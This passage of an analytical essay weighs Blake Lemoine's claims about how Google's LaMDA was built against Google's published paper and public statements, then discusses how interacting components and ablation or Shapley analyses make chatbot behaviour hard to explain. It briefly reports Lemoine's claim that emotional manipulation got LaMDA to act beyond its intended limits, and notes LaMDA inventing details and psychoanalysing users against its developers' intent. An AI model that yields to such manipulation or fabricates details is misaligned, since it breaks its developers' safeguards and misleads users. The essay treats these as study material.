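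In claim 9, "component" may mean an ability rather than a separate part. Lemoine told Marks that having a purpose was one of the major components that LaMDA had and GPT-3 lacked, because LaMDA was constantly trying to figure out what the other person wanted. A separate program could have done this, but the network could also have become more helpful through fine-tuning, in which case there would be no separate part to remove.

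### What Lemoine had access to

Lemoine told Wired that he had never read LaMDA's code, had joined the project late and had tested the system only through the chat window. This is probably the most important thing he said about his evidence, because a person using a chat window can see none of the things claimed about training and few of those claimed about connections.

Lemoine told Futurism much the same. In 2021, a safety team was deciding whether LaMDA was fit for use in Google's products. The team had many concerns, including bias, but couldn't find anyone of its own to deal with bias, so the vice-president in charge of safety asked Lemoine's manager, who recommended him. Testing LaMDA for bias was part of Lemoine's job for one quarter. He was "never directly on the team that built it".

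However, he had been testing unfinished software for the same lab since 2016. In YES! Magazine, he identifies it as the lab of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist. He had also invented an algorithm for reducing bias and helped the lab build it into its technology, which would have been difficult without learning something about how that technology worked. But he told Futurism that he had evaluated LaMDA "years later", so what he learned then was about older systems.

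Lemoine also knew Google's other products from the inside. He told TechTarget that he had had access to "the back end" and could see what Google's AI knew about him and other users, and that it could work out a person's religion, age, sexual orientation and habits. This shows that Google had powerful systems for making inferences about people and that Lemoine had seen what they produced, but not that LaMDA was connected to them. In the same interview, he spoke of "Google's AI" as if it were one thing. This shorthand is often harmless, but it makes it easier to move from "Google has an AI that knows your habits" to "LaMDA knows your habits".

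His account could still be partly right. A tester who had known a lab for five years might hear from a colleague that LaMDA had a new connection to Google Books. That would be hearsay, but it would still be some evidence, especially if several people said the same thing. But he doesn't say who told him. He gave Marks no source when he said that Google had joined all its AI systems together, and he gave Futurism none for the multimodal system except that he had played with it. With a name or a document, someone could check whether he had understood correctly.

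### What may have come from the chatbot

At least some of what Lemoine reported about LaMDA came from his conversations with it. Marks pointed out that a chatbot has no friends or family to spend time with. Lemoine said that he had asked LaMDA about this and that "it considers the developers who work on it" to be its friends and family, according to Mind Matters News. When Marks asked about the family, Lemoine said it had come up in one conversation that LaMDA considered Meena its mother and AlphaStar its father.

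The mother and father closely match the story he told Wired, in which Meena was the first component and AlphaStar did the training. He might have heard about Meena and AlphaStar from colleagues and mentioned them to LaMDA, which then described them as its parents. Or LaMDA might have produced the names first, and he might have taken them as information about how Google built it. LaMDA would not have needed special knowledge of its own construction to produce them, because Google had publicised both programs by early 2020 and either name could have come from the training text or a web search. A third possibility is that LaMDA's input contained accurate notes about its history.

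Other things Lemoine later said about LaMDA resemble what it wrote in March 2022. In his document, LaMDA calls itself "a learning artificial intelligence" that is learning more every day, and he later said that its training never stopped. It also describes being "constantly flooded with everything that is around me", and he later said that it was continually computing and was connected to everything at Google. He may have had independent reasons for saying these things, but the chatbot's description of itself would also have suggested them to him.

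LaMDA had written that it sometimes went days without talking to anyone and began to feel lonely. Marks objected that a program that isn't running can't feel anything. Lemoine answered that LaMDA was all of Google's AI and so never stopped running. He was using a claim about engineering to explain how the chatbot's statement could be true. But that statement was poor evidence, because in its next reply in the edited interview, LaMDA wrote that humans get lonely from "days and days of being separated" and that it did not have that separation.

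Lemoine also had a reason to take the chatbot's answers seriously, since the psychological study he had urged in TechTarget meant talking to the system. Psychologists learn a lot by asking people questions, but they also know that people are unreliable about the causes of their own behaviour, and having a kidney doesn't tell a person how it works. Even if LaMDA had been sentient, it might not have known which servers it was using.

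However, Lemoine did not believe everything LaMDA wrote. During the interview, he told it he had noticed it making up stories about things it had never done, such as being in a classroom. He also corrected it when it claimed its code contained variables for its emotions. His account of Pathways and back ends sounds more like it came from an engineer than from a chatbot that compared its body to a star-gate. If he had simply repeated LaMDA's descriptions of itself, he would also have had to explain why its first line in the interview introduces it as an "automatic language model for dialog applications".

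So the chatbot may have supplied part of his account, but nobody has established that it did. The full logs might help. If Lemoine typed "AlphaStar" before LaMDA did, at least the detail about the father came from him. If LaMDA produced the name unprompted, the next step would be to ask him whether he had already heard it from someone at Google.

### Whether he said that nobody understood it

Lemoine does not seem to have said that nobody at Google understood LaMDA. His admissions about its meditation and its weights were narrower. He also made several remarks about what Google's engineers knew, which are easy to confuse with that claim.

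Lemoine's most pointed claim is about an experiment to see whether emotional manipulation could make LaMDA do things it wasn't supposed to do. He told TechTarget that it could, and that the result was behaviour that "the developers did not believe possible". If he was right, the developers had made a wrong prediction, which is a serious matter for a safety test. But people can fail to predict something and still explain it afterwards.

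Lemoine told Futurism that people were wasting time on whether AI systems think at all and not spending enough on "transparency or model understandability". In June 2022 he had already called for experiments on LaMDA's possible cognition (Michigan Public, 2022). Neither remark suggests that he thought LaMDA was impossible to explain.

He even offered an explanation for one of LaMDA's behaviours. He told Futurism that Google had trained LaMDA to help users with their needs, and that it began to psychoanalyse them because it treated mental health as the most important need people have. He thought this was dangerous, because the developers had given what they considered a clear instruction and the system had interpreted it in a way they didn't intend. He was confident in this explanation, but it may be wrong, since he doesn't describe a test that would rule out other causes, such as LaMDA learning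 the behaviour from conversations in its training text.

He took the same view of AI in general. According to Mind Matters, when Marks suggested that computers only do what people program them to do, Lemoine replied that "literally everything" about how an AI system behaves comes from its programming or its training data. The only alternative he could think of was "pixie dust". This leaves open whether anyone can trace a particular reply to its cause.

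Lemoine came closest to connecting the number of parts with a failure of understanding when he spoke to Wired. He objected that Google had attached all the systems to LaMDA at the same time, which he said was "not a controlled experiment". In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one thing at a time, as Lemoine had done in his own tests for bias. If Google had connected Google Books one week and YouTube the next, it could have compared LaMDA's behaviour before and after each connection. Connecting everything at once would have ruled out that comparison, although Google's engineers might still have been able to disconnect the systems one at a time and see what changed.

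## How Google and others answered, and how each claim stands against the record

Google's public replies to Lemoine were almost entirely about whether LaMDA was sentient. The company disputed part of his account of how LaMDA was built, but did not publish an answer to each of his engineering claims. The January 2022 paper is still the best evidence on most of those claims. It came out months before the dispute became public, so it wasn't written to refute him.

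### Google's statements

Google first answered through a spokesperson, Brian Gabriel. Genetic Literacy Project's *Artificial sentience* (2022) reprinted his statement that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns. He said Google had told Lemoine that there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient "(and lots of evidence against it)". The two people who had looked into the claim were Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation.

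Agüera y Arcas was also an author of the LaMDA paper, so he was well placed to know what the system consisted of. But the review may not have required anyone to check. Lemoine told TechTarget that he asked the head of Responsible Innovation what evidence would convince her, and that she answered, "Nothing. Programs can't be sentient." If his account of this private conversation is accurate, she could have rejected his claim without finding out how many parts the program had.

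Google added on Monday 13 June that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews under its AI Principles, its published rules for AI work, according to Metz's *No, Google’s AI is not sentient*. Google also said that "hundreds of researchers and engineers" had conversed with LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such wide-ranging assertions. This is some evidence about what LaMDA was like to talk to but hardly any about its parts, because people can use a chat window without learning what is behind it. The reviews may have covered the system's design, but Google did not publish them.

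After it dismissed Lemoine in July, Google said it had found "Blake's claims that LaMDA is sentient to be wholly unfounded", according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*. Other outlets shortened this, including Lincoln Daily News, which reported that Google found "his claims on LaMDA" to be wholly unfounded. A reader could easily take that to include what he had said about Meena and Google Maps, but Google's full sentence is only about sentience.

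Google said it dismissed the engineer for breaching its employment and data security policies, including the need to "safeguard product information", as CNN (2022) reported. The accusation doesn't confirm anything he said about AlphaStar, because the conversations he published were product information whether or not his claims were true. It may help explain why Google's replies gave so little detail, since a company that dismisses an engineer for revealing details of an unreleased product is unlikely to correct him by publishing a list of the product's parts.

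Google's July statement cited the research paper as evidence of the work that went into LaMDA's "responsible development". Google did not say whether the paper still described the system Lemoine had used. It also told the press that it would continue its "careful development of language models", so it evidently still considered LaMDA a language model.

Google's closest response to the engineering claims appears in Wired's interview with Lemoine. After his sentences on Meena, AlphaStar and Pathways, Wired inserted a note that Google disputed the description. The note doesn't specify which part, so Google could have been disputing all three statements or only one.

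Lemoine next claimed that Google had then plugged in every other AI system it could. Wired added no note to this claim, but that does not mean Google agreed with it. Wired may not have asked about it, or Google may have declined to discuss how its products were connected. Elsewhere in the interview, Lemoine said that Google had sent a cease and desist order to a lawyer acting for LaMDA, and a note adds that Google says it did not. Google was therefore willing to contest individual statements, but two notes in a long interview are not a complete list of what it considered false.

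A Google spokeswoman also said that LaMDA "tends to follow along with prompts and leading questions", according to The Conversation's *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?*. The science-fiction writer Peter Watts gives a good example in *The Jovian Duck*. Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and it replied that it was a person. When the Washington Post's reporter asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered no and called itself "an AI-powered dialog agent". This bears indirectly on the engineering claims, because if Lemoine had asked LaMDA whether it was connected to Google Maps, a yes would have been very weak evidence that it was.

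The outside critics didn't settle what LaMDA was made of either. Marcus's comparison with autocomplete leaves out the search system, the calculator and the translator. Lemoine was right that this description was incomplete, but those three tools are only a small part of Google's AI.

### A commenter who claimed to work with LaMDA

The most direct contradiction of Lemoine came from an anonymous source. In response to the Wired interview, someone started a thread called *Lamda is not an LLM* (large language model) on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. The opening post described LaMDA as a language model that AlphaStar was retraining "in real-time", with full access to Google Search, Books and Maps. This went further than Lemoine, who had told Wired that Google used AlphaStar to train LaMDA and, separately, that LaMDA could update its model during use.

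A commenter who claimed to work with LaMDA replied, "Blake is not reliable here." The commenter said they could not say much beyond what Google had published, "which directly refutes him".

Another user then asked three questions about LaMDA:

- Was there any cycle in its computation, such as recurrence?
- Did it have any medium-term memory, lasting longer than the network's calculations for one reply but not as long as its weights?
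- Did it use tools that were not neural networks, such as searches or calculators?

The answer was "No, no, yes according to the LaMDA paper", and the user who had asked took it as coming from the insider.

The first answer applies only to the network itself. In a recurrent network, the results of one step feed into the next step inside the network. A decoder-only Transformer has no such loop, because each calculation runs from the first layer to the last. But LaMDA's software adds each new word to the network's input and also sends search results back to it, so LaMDA's earlier output still affects what it writes next.

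The user then asked whether there was any truth in the claim about real-time updating. The insider did not answer in the thread. One person objected to the idea of AI companies sharing more about their methods, and another wrote that retraining mid-conversation was well beyond anything in the paper.

It is hard to give the insider much weight. Nobody in the thread confirmed who the commenter was, and "I work with LaMDA" could mean that the commenter helped build it or, like Lemoine, mainly talked to it. The three answers also match the published paper so closely that anyone who had read it could have written them. Lemoine at least gave his name, and Google confirmed that he had worked there.

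The commenter also overstated the case. The paper contradicts several of Lemoine's claims, but it supports one and doesn't address others. If the commenter was genuine, the most useful part of the reply was that the published account still described LaMDA well in June 2022, after Google had announced LaMDA 2. That is a reason to lean slightly towards the paper, but not enough to decide a claim on its own.

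### Chatbots and their purposes

Lemoine's first claim, that LaMDA is a system for generating chatbots, is **supported**. Thoppilan and colleagues call their method a recipe for generating "LaMDAs", and they used the same network to play the role of Mount Everest and to recommend music. They also describe LaMDA as a family of language models. One network given different opening lines can be both a language model and a system for generating chatbots, though Lemoine sometimes spoke as if it could not.

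He also said LaMDA had a component for working out the purpose of a conversation (claim 9). If he meant a separate part, the paper **contradicts** him, because a single network does everything except the work of the three tools.

The music chatbot shows how LaMDA could have seemed to have such a component. It recommended songs in response to requests like "play anything" and "something else that is similar". Thoppilan and colleagues explain that the opening lines set music as the topic, so the network interpreted "anything" as "recommend me any music". Someone who couldn't see those lines might well think LaMDA had worked out the purpose for itself.

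### Meena, AlphaStar and Pathways

**Meena (claim 2).** Google said in 2021 that it had built LaMDA on its research into Transformer models trained on dialogue, according to Lincoln Daily News. Meena was the best-known product of that research. Four researchers (Romal Thoppilan, Jamie Hall, Apoorv Kulshreshtha and Quoc Le) co-wrote both the Meena and LaMDA papers. The LaMDA researchers borrowed Meena's procedure for choosing a reply, and they tested LaMDA on the same 1,477 short conversations that Google had used to test Meena.

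Meena was LaMDA's predecessor, but that doesn't make it a component of LaMDA. Thoppilan and colleagues trained their network on a new collection of dialogues and web pages, and they describe no step in which it uses Meena or starts from Meena's weights. Even if Google had copied all of Meena's 2.6 billion parameters into the largest LaMDA, they would have made up less than 2% of its 137 billion. The claim that Meena was a working component is **contradicted** for the LaMDA in the paper.

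This also weakens what Lemoine called his only hard scientific conclusion, that LaMDA was a different kind of system from Meena and GPT-3. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* describes LaMDA's architecture as similar to the GPT family's. Lemoine told TechTarget that the colleague who had helped him interview LaMDA saw a smaller jump from Meena to LaMDA than he did.

**AlphaStar (claim 3).** In January 2019, DeepMind introduced AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight each other in real time. By that autumn, it ranked above 99.8% of active human players. AlphaStar first learned to imitate records of human games. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, it played huge numbers of matches against versions of itself, with a reward for winning, and its training program adjusted its weights to make the winning moves more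 likely.

A conversation has no winner, so to use this method on LaMDA, Google would have had to find something else to reward. The paper describes a simpler process in which the network learned to predict text, including the ratings that crowdworkers had given. A commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that, at a glance, the paper contains nothing about AlphaStar or reinforcement learning.

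The writer Gwern Branwen, commenting there, disagreed about the second part. He argued that LaMDA's training was reinforcement learning in a broad sense, because people had demonstrated good uses of the tools and the network had learned to choose the same actions. In his view, LaMDA and AlphaStar both learned by imitating people.

But using a related method is not the same as using AlphaStar. Thoppilan and colleagues define LaMDA as the model with "all of the fine-tunings described above", and none of these involves AlphaStar, so the claim is **contradicted** for the LaMDA in the paper. Google also disputed this part of the Wired interview.

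**Pathways (claim 4).** In October 2021, Google presented Pathways as a plan for a single network that could learn many tasks and take in images and sounds as well as text. By spring 2022, the name also referred to software that could train one network across thousands of chips. Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters trained using this software, that April.

Thoppilan and colleagues, however, report that they trained LaMDA with different software, a framework called Lingvo, and used a method called GSPMD to divide the work among the chips. The claim is therefore **contradicted** for their version. Of all Lemoine's claims about training, this is the most likely to be true of LaMDA 2, since Google had Pathways working by the time it announced that version.

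### Search, Maps, YouTube and Books

Lemoine was right that LaMDA could query another system during a conversation (claim 6). In the blog post that accompanied the paper, Thoppilan and colleagues write that it learned to call an external information retrieval system "during its interaction with the user". The idea of connecting a chatbot to other services wasn't new at Google. The paper compares LaMDA with an earlier system that called outside services to sell cinema tickets, and its acknowledgements name three of the people who built that system.

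It is less clear what LaMDA was searching. Gwern compared it with WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web. He noticed that the crowdworkers who trained LaMDA used live web addresses and that the paper does not mention a fixed collection of saved pages. From this he inferred that LaMDA could probably fetch pages from the open web, perhaps any page on it.

The first half of that inference is stronger than the second. The retrieval system could give the current time, so at least some of its information was live. But the network sent the retrieval system a line of text and got back a ranked list of short extracts, each with its web address. An ordinary search engine does the same using an index it has already built. In the description, the network never chooses an address and opens the page.

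Lemoine also named Maps, YouTube and Books, but none of these services is among the toolset's three tools. A direct connection to them is therefore **contradicted** for this version, while a connection to some kind of search system is **supported**.

A user could easily get a different impression. Suppose someone asks LaMDA when a chemist's shop closes. The network sends the question to the retrieval system, which returns the shop's name and "6 pm". If the retrieval system was Google Search, that information might have come from Google Maps. The user would see an answer that only Maps seemed likely to have, although LaMDA had no connection to Maps.

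The music chatbot could have created the same impression about YouTube, since it linked to real videos and its software ranked replies with YouTube links higher. But about 7% of its replies contained a broken link. If the links had come straight from YouTube, nearly all of them should have worked. The network may sometimes have generated an address without looking it up, or the search system may have returned an old one.

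For the same reason, the broader claim that Google had connected all its AI systems to LaMDA (claim 5) is **contradicted** for the version of LaMDA in the paper. Google connected chatbots to several of these services from 2023, but that isn't evidence that LaMDA was connected to them earlier.

Claim 10, about a system that took in text, images and sounds and could use nearly all of Google's services, is **undetermined**. It can't describe the LaMDA in the paper, which took in only text, but Lemoine may have meant another project. Google's published plans for Pathways included a network that could handle all three kinds of input, so it is quite believable that someone there had a prototype. Only Lemoine has said that it could use "essentially every" Google service.

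### Learning and memory

The paper is fairly clear that LaMDA's weights did not change while people were using it, so claim 7 is **contradicted** for the version it describes. Thoppilan and colleagues changed the weights in the first round of training and in fine-tuning, and they describe no further changes during conversations. They chose to use the toolset instead of continual training.

But Lemoine may well have seen something that looked like learning. In one of the paper's examples, the network drafts a reply giving Rafael Nadal's age as 31, which must be an old figure from its training text. The search system returns 35, and the network changes the reply to 35. Nadal turned 36 on 3 June 2022. If someone had asked his age on 2 June and again on 4 June, and the search system was up to date, LaMDA would have answered 35 and then 36. It would have looked as if LaMDA had learned about the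 birthday overnight, even though its weights had not changed. An engineer could check by switching off the search system and asking again. If LaMDA went back to 31, the new age had come from the search result.

Adding text to a chatbot's input can also make it appear to learn. The Mount Everest chatbot started from a one-line greeting. If an engineer added a line saying that a storm had closed the north side that morning, the chatbot could tell every visitor about the storm until the engineer deleted that line. The user sees neither the greeting nor the changes, so the chatbot would seem to have learned about the storm and then forgotten it.

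Even a reply that improves for no visible reason isn't good evidence. Thoppilan and colleagues note that LaMDA's responses are "non-deterministic", so the same question can get different answers. Someone who gets a poor answer on Monday and a better one to the same question on Tuesday may have gotten the better one by chance.

Some of LaMDA's conversations eventually changed its weights, because Google fine-tuned it on replies that people had rated. An engineer could loosely call this learning from conversations, but it is the batch learning that Lemoine mentioned to Marks, not online learning.

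The claim that LaMDA remembered people from one conversation to the next (claim 8) is **undetermined**. Thoppilan and colleagues describe no store of past conversations, and the supposed insider said that LaMDA had no medium-term memory. But the paper doesn't cover the chat page that Google's staff used, which could have saved old conversations and added them to the input.

Lemoine's evidence for it is weak, though. If he began their last session by typing that it was time for the fourth meditation lesson, that message alone was enough for LaMDA to respond as if it remembered the first three.

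Thoppilan and colleagues also list faults that LaMDA still had after fine-tuning. It might repeatedly promise to answer a question in the future, which can sound like a plan, or "make up incorrect details about the user". An invented detail can sound like a memory, especially if it happens to be right. After months of conversation, a user would probably have come across a few lucky guesses and would remember them more easily than the misses. A better test of memory would be to give LaMDA an unusual fact, such as a made-up name for a boat, and ask for it in a new session without hints.

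### Whether LaMDA 2 was different

Lemoine has a good reply to most of these verdicts. The paper describes the first LaMDA, and he says he used LaMDA 2. Google announced LaMDA 2 in May 2022, but companies usually have staff try a new version before announcing it, so he could well have been using it in March. Google doesn't seem to have published a comparable paper on LaMDA 2. The network that Thoppilan and colleagues tested may also have been several months old when their paper came out, which would have left more time for changes.

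The toolset's design strengthens this reply. The toolset tries every query on all its tools, so Google's engineers could have added Maps as a fourth and got results from it without changing the network's weights. A query about a chemist's shop that the network already sent to the search system would also have gone to Maps. The network might have needed more training to use the results well, but a basic connection could have been quick to add. The absence of Maps from a paper published in January is therefore weak evidence about what LaMDA 2 could do in March.

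Other claims would have required much more. For LaMDA 2 to learn online, Google would have had to adopt the kind of continual training that its researchers had just described as difficult, and let unreviewed conversations change a system it was still testing for safety. Connecting every AI system at the company would have required dozens of teams to cooperate, and it would be surprising if only one person had mentioned it. The change of version does least to support Lemoine's account of Meena and AlphaStar, because he described them as the first steps in building LaMDA, and those steps should have come before the paper. He could still be right if Google trained a completely new network for LaMDA 2, but then it would be odd to start the story with Meena.

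There are also some signs of continuity. Thoppilan and colleagues write in their blog post that in one demonstration they hard-coded only LaMDA's first line, which began "Hello, I'm a friendly". In the document Lemoine sent to executives, LaMDA's first line in March was "Hi! I'm a knowledgeable, friendly and always helpful automatic language model for dialog applications." The resemblance suggests that engineers had set up his chatbot the same way, with a fixed greeting in front of a language model, but it doesn't show which tools were attached. Lemoine had also been testing LaMDA since autumn 2021, so at least some of what he saw probably came from the first version.

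If the change of version means the paper is not a reliable guide to LaMDA 2, then it is not evidence for or against Lemoine's claims about that version. That would leave only the word of Lemoine, who had not read the code and did not name his sources. Most of the claims are undetermined for LaMDA 2, though some are much less likely than others.

| No. | Claim | The LaMDA in the January 2022 paper | LaMDA 2 |
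|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It generates chatbots | Supported | Supported: Google used it for several demonstrations |
| 2 | Meena is a component | Contradicted, though Meena was its ancestor | Undetermined, unlikely |
| 3 | Google used AlphaStar to train it | Contradicted | Undetermined, unlikely |
| 4 | Google used Pathways to make it efficient | Contradicted | Undetermined, plausible |
| 5 | Google connected all its AI systems to it | Contradicted | Undetermined, very unlikely |
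| 6 | It can query Google's services live | Supported for a search system, contradicted for direct links to Maps, YouTube and Books | Undetermined, plausible for some services |
| 7 | Its model changes during use | Contradicted | Undetermined, unlikely |
| 8 | It remembers people between conversations | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| 9 | It has a separate component for purpose | Contradicted | Undetermined, unlikely |
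| 10 | Google had a system for text, images and sounds that could use nearly all its services | Undetermined, but it was not this LaMDA | Undetermined |

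## What it would have taken to explain LaMDA's behaviour

In interviews, Blake Lemoine made LaMDA sound hard to explain because it was connected to so many other systems. The system in Google's January 2022 paper was much smaller, with one neural network and three tools, so it is a better test of the claim that nobody understood LaMDA. If engineers couldn't explain that system's replies, connecting it to Google Maps is unlikely to have made them easier to explain.

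One of LaMDA's odder replies makes a good test case. While checking LaMDA for religious bias, Lemoine asked it to play a religious officiant in different places and name its religion. He told Mind Matters that it did quite well, so he tried Israel as a trick question, because naming any one religion would show bias. LaMDA answered that it would serve "the one true religion, the Jedi Order". Lemoine thought it was using humour to avoid a tense question. He may have been right, but his only evidence was the conversation itself.

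### Knowing how the system works and knowing why it wrote something

Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy-making and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, told MSNBC that LaMDA wasn't sentient by any reasonable meaning of the word. She gave as her reason that "I understand pretty well how the system works", ZDNet reported. She is not the Margaret Mitchell who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team.

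In the same article, ZDNet claimed that LaMDA's creators did not know with certainty which patterns of activity in the network let it chat. ZDNet gave no source, but the claim is very likely true. The researchers measured what the network wrote rather than what happened inside it, and in early 2022 nobody could explain a particular reply by examining the weights of such a large network.

Mitchell and ZDNet can both be right. Mitchell knew that LaMDA's network learned to predict text. That is enough to explain why it could write fluently about friends it didn't have, but not why it picked the Jedi Order over Judaism.

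The NESS (2022), a blog, also rejected the idea that LaMDA was sentient, but for nearly the opposite reason to Mitchell's. The post argued that people don't know exactly how such systems arrive at their output, because the systems learned to do it in training. The two disagree less than they seem to if Mitchell's claim was about the general procedure and the blog's was about particular outputs.

Google's researchers could explain some of LaMDA's behaviour. Thoppilan and colleagues write that they looked through replies with low scores for safety or groundedness and used what they found to develop targeted fixes. An engineer can make a type of mistake less common this way without knowing what caused each instance. The researchers were less sure why groundedness improved with the size of the network, suggesting that "perhaps" larger networks could memorise more uncommon facts. They also acknowledged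 that combining many safety rules into a single score made it hard to tell the rules apart.

### What was hidden, and from whom

*How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), by Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, gives three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reaches its results. A company or government may keep the algorithm secret. People may lack the training to read it. Or the algorithm may have learned its own rules from a lot of data, and even an expert with full access can fail to follow them. Training selects weights that give good results, whether or not a person could make sense of them. One of Burrell's examples was a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It didn't break the job down into steps a person would recognise, such as looking for a loop and then a straight line.

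Google kept a lot from the public, such as the safety threshold, the settings on the staff chat page and most of the details of LaMDA 2. Without expertise, the public would not have understood much of the rest. Even if Google had put all of LaMDA's code and weights online, most people couldn't have done anything with them.

Limited access to the system was probably a bigger obstacle for Lemoine than lack of expertise, since he had a master's degree in computer science and years of experience at Google. But he told LaMDA in March 2022, "I can look into your programming", and later told Wired that he had never read the code. If both statements are accurate, some of what he didn't know about LaMDA was in code he could have read.

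The engineers who built LaMDA had the code and could read it, so their main obstacle was the scale of what the network had learned. The largest version had 137 billion weights. Reading one every second would take over 4,300 years and still wouldn't explain why LaMDA had mentioned the Jedi. Of Burrell's three reasons, only scale could support the strongest reading of the claim, that nobody could have found out why LaMDA behaved as it did.

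### Why joined parts are hard to separate

Google researchers had written about a related problem seven years earlier. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued that machine-learning systems are quick to build but often very expensive to maintain, partly because of entanglement. A model learns how much to rely on each input in the presence of all the others, so when engineers change one input, the model may use all the rest differently. The researchers summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

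For example, a spam filter might use the sender's country and the number of links in an email. If the country data becomes unreliable, the filter will learn to rely more on links the next time engineers retrain it. Newsletters with many links may then start going to spam, although nobody has changed the part of the program that counts links. An engineer who looks only at that part will find nothing wrong.

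Sculley and colleagues also warned about "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. LaMDA could have used another system's output in this way, or had its own output used. In the published conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA got its fact about flower arranging from the second search result. If the search team had changed the order of the results that week, LaMDA might have written about something else without anyone on the LaMDA team changing anything.

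"Changes everything" is a slogan, and many changes have effects too small to notice. Sculley and colleagues were also drawing general lessons from experience, years before LaMDA existed. Their paper is good evidence that people at Google knew how hard it can be to isolate a fault in a system like this, but it doesn't show that anyone tried and failed to isolate one in LaMDA.

The results of switching off one part of LaMDA would also be hard to interpret, because its network had learned to send queries to a search system and read the results. If engineers disconnected the search system, the network would still write queries but get nothing back, and it might do worse than a network that had never learned to search. Engineers would learn how much the finished system depended on search, but not how LaMDA would have behaved if it had been trained without it.

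### What a log could have explained

The easiest way to start explaining the Jedi reply would have been to look at a log of it. A useful log would have to include:

- the complete input, with any opening lines that Lemoine couldn't see
- the version of the network and its settings
- every candidate reply, with its ratings
- any queries to the tools, and the results
- the seed, a number that lets engineers repeat the same random choices.

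In an example with invented ratings, the log contains two candidates. The network rates "I would be a rabbi" 0.95 for sensible, 0.5 for specific and 0.1 for interesting, and the Jedi reply 0.75, 0.8 and 0.9. LaMDA's ranking formula counts sensibleness three times, so the rabbi reply scores 3.45 and the Jedi reply 3.95. Without the rating for interestingness, the rabbi reply would rank first, by 3.35 to 3.05. An engineer could then say that LaMDA made the joke because its ranking step rewarded interesting replies.

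The log might instead show that the safety filter had removed every reply that named a real religion, perhaps because its rules covered religious bias. The joke would then have been the best remaining reply. Lemoine couldn't have distinguished these two explanations from each other, or from his own, through the chat window.

Neither explanation covers why the network came up with a Jedi candidate. But engineers could test Lemoine's idea about tension without looking at the weights. They could ask the same question 200 times each about Israel, Norway and a few dozen other places, and count the jokes. They would need many repetitions because LaMDA chose its words partly at random. If the Jedi turned up as often in answers about Norway as in answers about Israel, tension would be a poor explanation.

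In a blog post that Last Week in AI quoted, Lemoine called for a "rigorous experimentation program" on LaMDA.

### What LaMDA's test scores show about combinations

A factorial test tries every combination of the factors that might matter, whereas an ablation removes one part of a system. Thoppilan and colleagues give enough figures in an appendix for a small factorial test of two factors, the size of the network and whether it had been fine-tuned.

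| Percentage of replies | Small network (2 billion parameters), before fine-tuning | Small network, after | Large network (137 billion parameters), before fine-tuning | Large network, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 76.6 | 81.8 | 80.2 | 92.3 |
| Safe | 84.8 | 93.8 | 88.0 | 95.2 |
| Grounded, of those making claims about the world | 45.0 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 73.2 |

Fine-tuning the small network raised groundedness by 8 points, and making the network larger without fine-tuning raised it by 12.9. If the two effects added up, doing both would have raised it by 20.9 points, but the actual increase was 28.2. The extra 7.3 points are an interaction effect, which can't be attributed to either change alone. Sensibleness had a similar interaction effect of 6.9 points.

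For safety, the interaction was −1.8 points, so the two changes together did slightly less than the sum of their separate effects. That may be because the fine-tuned small network was already at 93.8% and had little room to improve. It may also be chance, since the safety test covered only 1,458 turns.

Fine-tuning added 8 points to one network's groundedness score and 15.3 to the large network's, so its effect depended on the network. These figures don't explain why it helped the large network more. Perhaps that network was better at reading search results.

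The appendix also has scores for the large network between its two stages of fine-tuning. Groundedness rose from 57.9% to 67.9% after Google trained the network for quality and safety, and then to 73.2% after Google trained it to use the tools. Oddly, the second stage, which taught LaMDA to look things up, added only about half as much as the first. But the researchers didn't test a network trained only to use the tools, which might have gained much more or much less than 5.3 points.

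### A worked example with three components

An invented example shows how engineers could divide the credit when they have tested every combination. A company has a chatbot with three components that it can switch on and off:

- retrieval, which looks things up
- a safety filter, which blocks risky replies
- a ranker, which picks the best of several replies.

The company tests all eight combinations on the same kinds of questions.

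| Components switched on | Good answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Retrieval | 60% |
| Safety filter | 48% |
| Ranker | 55% |
| Retrieval and safety filter | 59% |
| Retrieval and ranker | 75% |
| Safety filter and ranker | 53% |
| All three | 72% |

Switched on separately, retrieval adds 10 points, the safety filter takes away 2 and the ranker adds 5, for a total of 13. Switching on all three together adds 22, so the remaining 9 points come from interactions between them.

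Most of the interaction is between retrieval and the ranker. Together they add 25 points, which is 10 more than the sum of their separate effects. This makes sense, because retrieval gives the ranker some well-informed replies to choose from. Retrieval and the safety filter interact by 1 point, and the filter and the ranker don't interact. The three pairs add up to 11 points, but the total interaction is 9, so there is also an interaction of −2 points that appears only when all three components are on.

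If the engineers removed one component at a time from the full system, they would get different answers. The score would fall by 19 points without retrieval and by 13 without the ranker, but rise by 3 without the safety filter. These contributions add up to 29 points, more than the 22 to share out, because this method counts the bonus for combining retrieval with the ranker twice.

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a group whose members achieve more together than separately. Applying his method to the chatbot would mean adding its components one at a time in every possible order, recording how much each one changes the score, and averaging each component's changes across all the orders.

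| Order of adding | Retrieval | Safety filter | Ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, filter, ranker | +10 | −1 | +13 |
| Retrieval, ranker, filter | +10 | −3 | +15 |
| Filter, retrieval, ranker | +11 | −2 | +13 |
| Filter, ranker, retrieval | +19 | −2 | +5 |
| Ranker, retrieval, filter | +20 | −3 | +5 |
| Ranker, filter, retrieval | +19 | −2 | +5 |
| **Average (Shapley share)** | **+14.83** | **−2.17** | **+9.33** |

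Apart from rounding, the shares add up to 22, so none of the improvement is missing or counted twice. They split the total fairly, but they don't describe how the chatbot works. A manager who saw only these averages wouldn't know that the ranker adds 5 points without retrieval and 15 with it.

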